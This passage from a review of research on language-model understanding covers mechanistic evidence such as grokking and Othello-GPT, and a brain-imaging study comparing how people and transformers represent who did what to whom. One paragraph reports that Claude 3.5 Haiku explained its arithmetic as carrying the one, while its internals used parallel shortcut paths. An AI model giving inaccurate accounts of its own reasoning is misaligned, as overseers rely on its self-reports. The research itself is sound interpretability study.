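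Beckmann and Queloz find evidence of each kind in at least some models. For the last kind, they point to grokking, in which a network in training seems for a long time only to memorise its examples, then abruptly begins to get new ones right, usually while its internal workings become simpler.

But a model that has learned a rule may still use shortcuts alongside it. Lindsey and colleagues saw this when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92, another used the 6 and the 9 to find that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also helped the model predict the year of a journal volume from its volume number, so it was more than a memorized sum. Othello-GPT, the network trained on records of board games,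 seemed to rely less on its internal board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were then enough.

In a commentary on *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Downes (2026) identifies this lack of parsimony as the difference between models and people, who prefer a single overriding principle. This would help explain why a model can answer one question about snakes from a general concept and a reworded version from a memorised phrase. It also means that finding a snake concept inside a model does not show that the model used it to produce any particular answer.

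The framework will persuade only those who accept its premise that understanding is a grasp of connections. If that premise is true, features and the links between them are the right evidence. Bender and Koller would not accept it, because they hold that meaning depends on what speakers intend.

### When word order changes the meaning

"The snake bit the boy" and "The boy bit the snake" contain the same words, so averaging their word vectors gives the same result for both. A brain-imaging study in the journal *eLife* tested whether models represent such differences as people do. Dolan (2026) reports in *Human brains track who did what to whom in ways AI language models don't* that earlier studies had found that transformers' vectors predict brain activity well, but that critics attributed much of this to how the researchers had split their data. Most of those studies also used natural stories,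 in which sentences with different meanings usually contain different words.

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote 108 sentences in six groups. Within a group, some sentences had the same nouns in different roles, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty people read all the sentences while their brains were scanned. For every pair of sentences, the researchers computed how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's representations were, then correlated the two sets of similarities. Another 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

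Every kind of model matched the brain to some extent across all 5,778 pairs, because most pairs differ in their words. The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs within a group, using brain activity from the regions that process language.

| Representation of a sentence | Match with brain activity | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
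| Transformer vectors, average of five models | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of who did what to whom | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

Sentences with exchanged roles were more alike in the transformers than in people's brain activity or ratings. This counts against the idea that models organise sentences as people do, and fits Beckmann and Queloz's view that any understanding models have works differently. The five transformers were mostly small and several years old, but Llama 3, a newer model, also had negative correlations in most of its layers.

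Fodor and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not show that models confuse the biter with the bitten. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the same pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any representation in the table. Wu and colleagues had also found information about roles inside models. They compared the models' activity for sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formal descriptions of who did what. The activity was closer to the correct description than to one with the names exchanged, although the weakest model did little better than chance.

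It is also unclear how far the brain measure reflects what people understand. People's ratings of the 918 pairs barely correlated with the brain activity, perhaps because the raters compared sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. Even the best match, 0.070, is weak, and it came from a representation that relied on a language model, because the researchers had used GPT-4 to identify who did what in each sentence.
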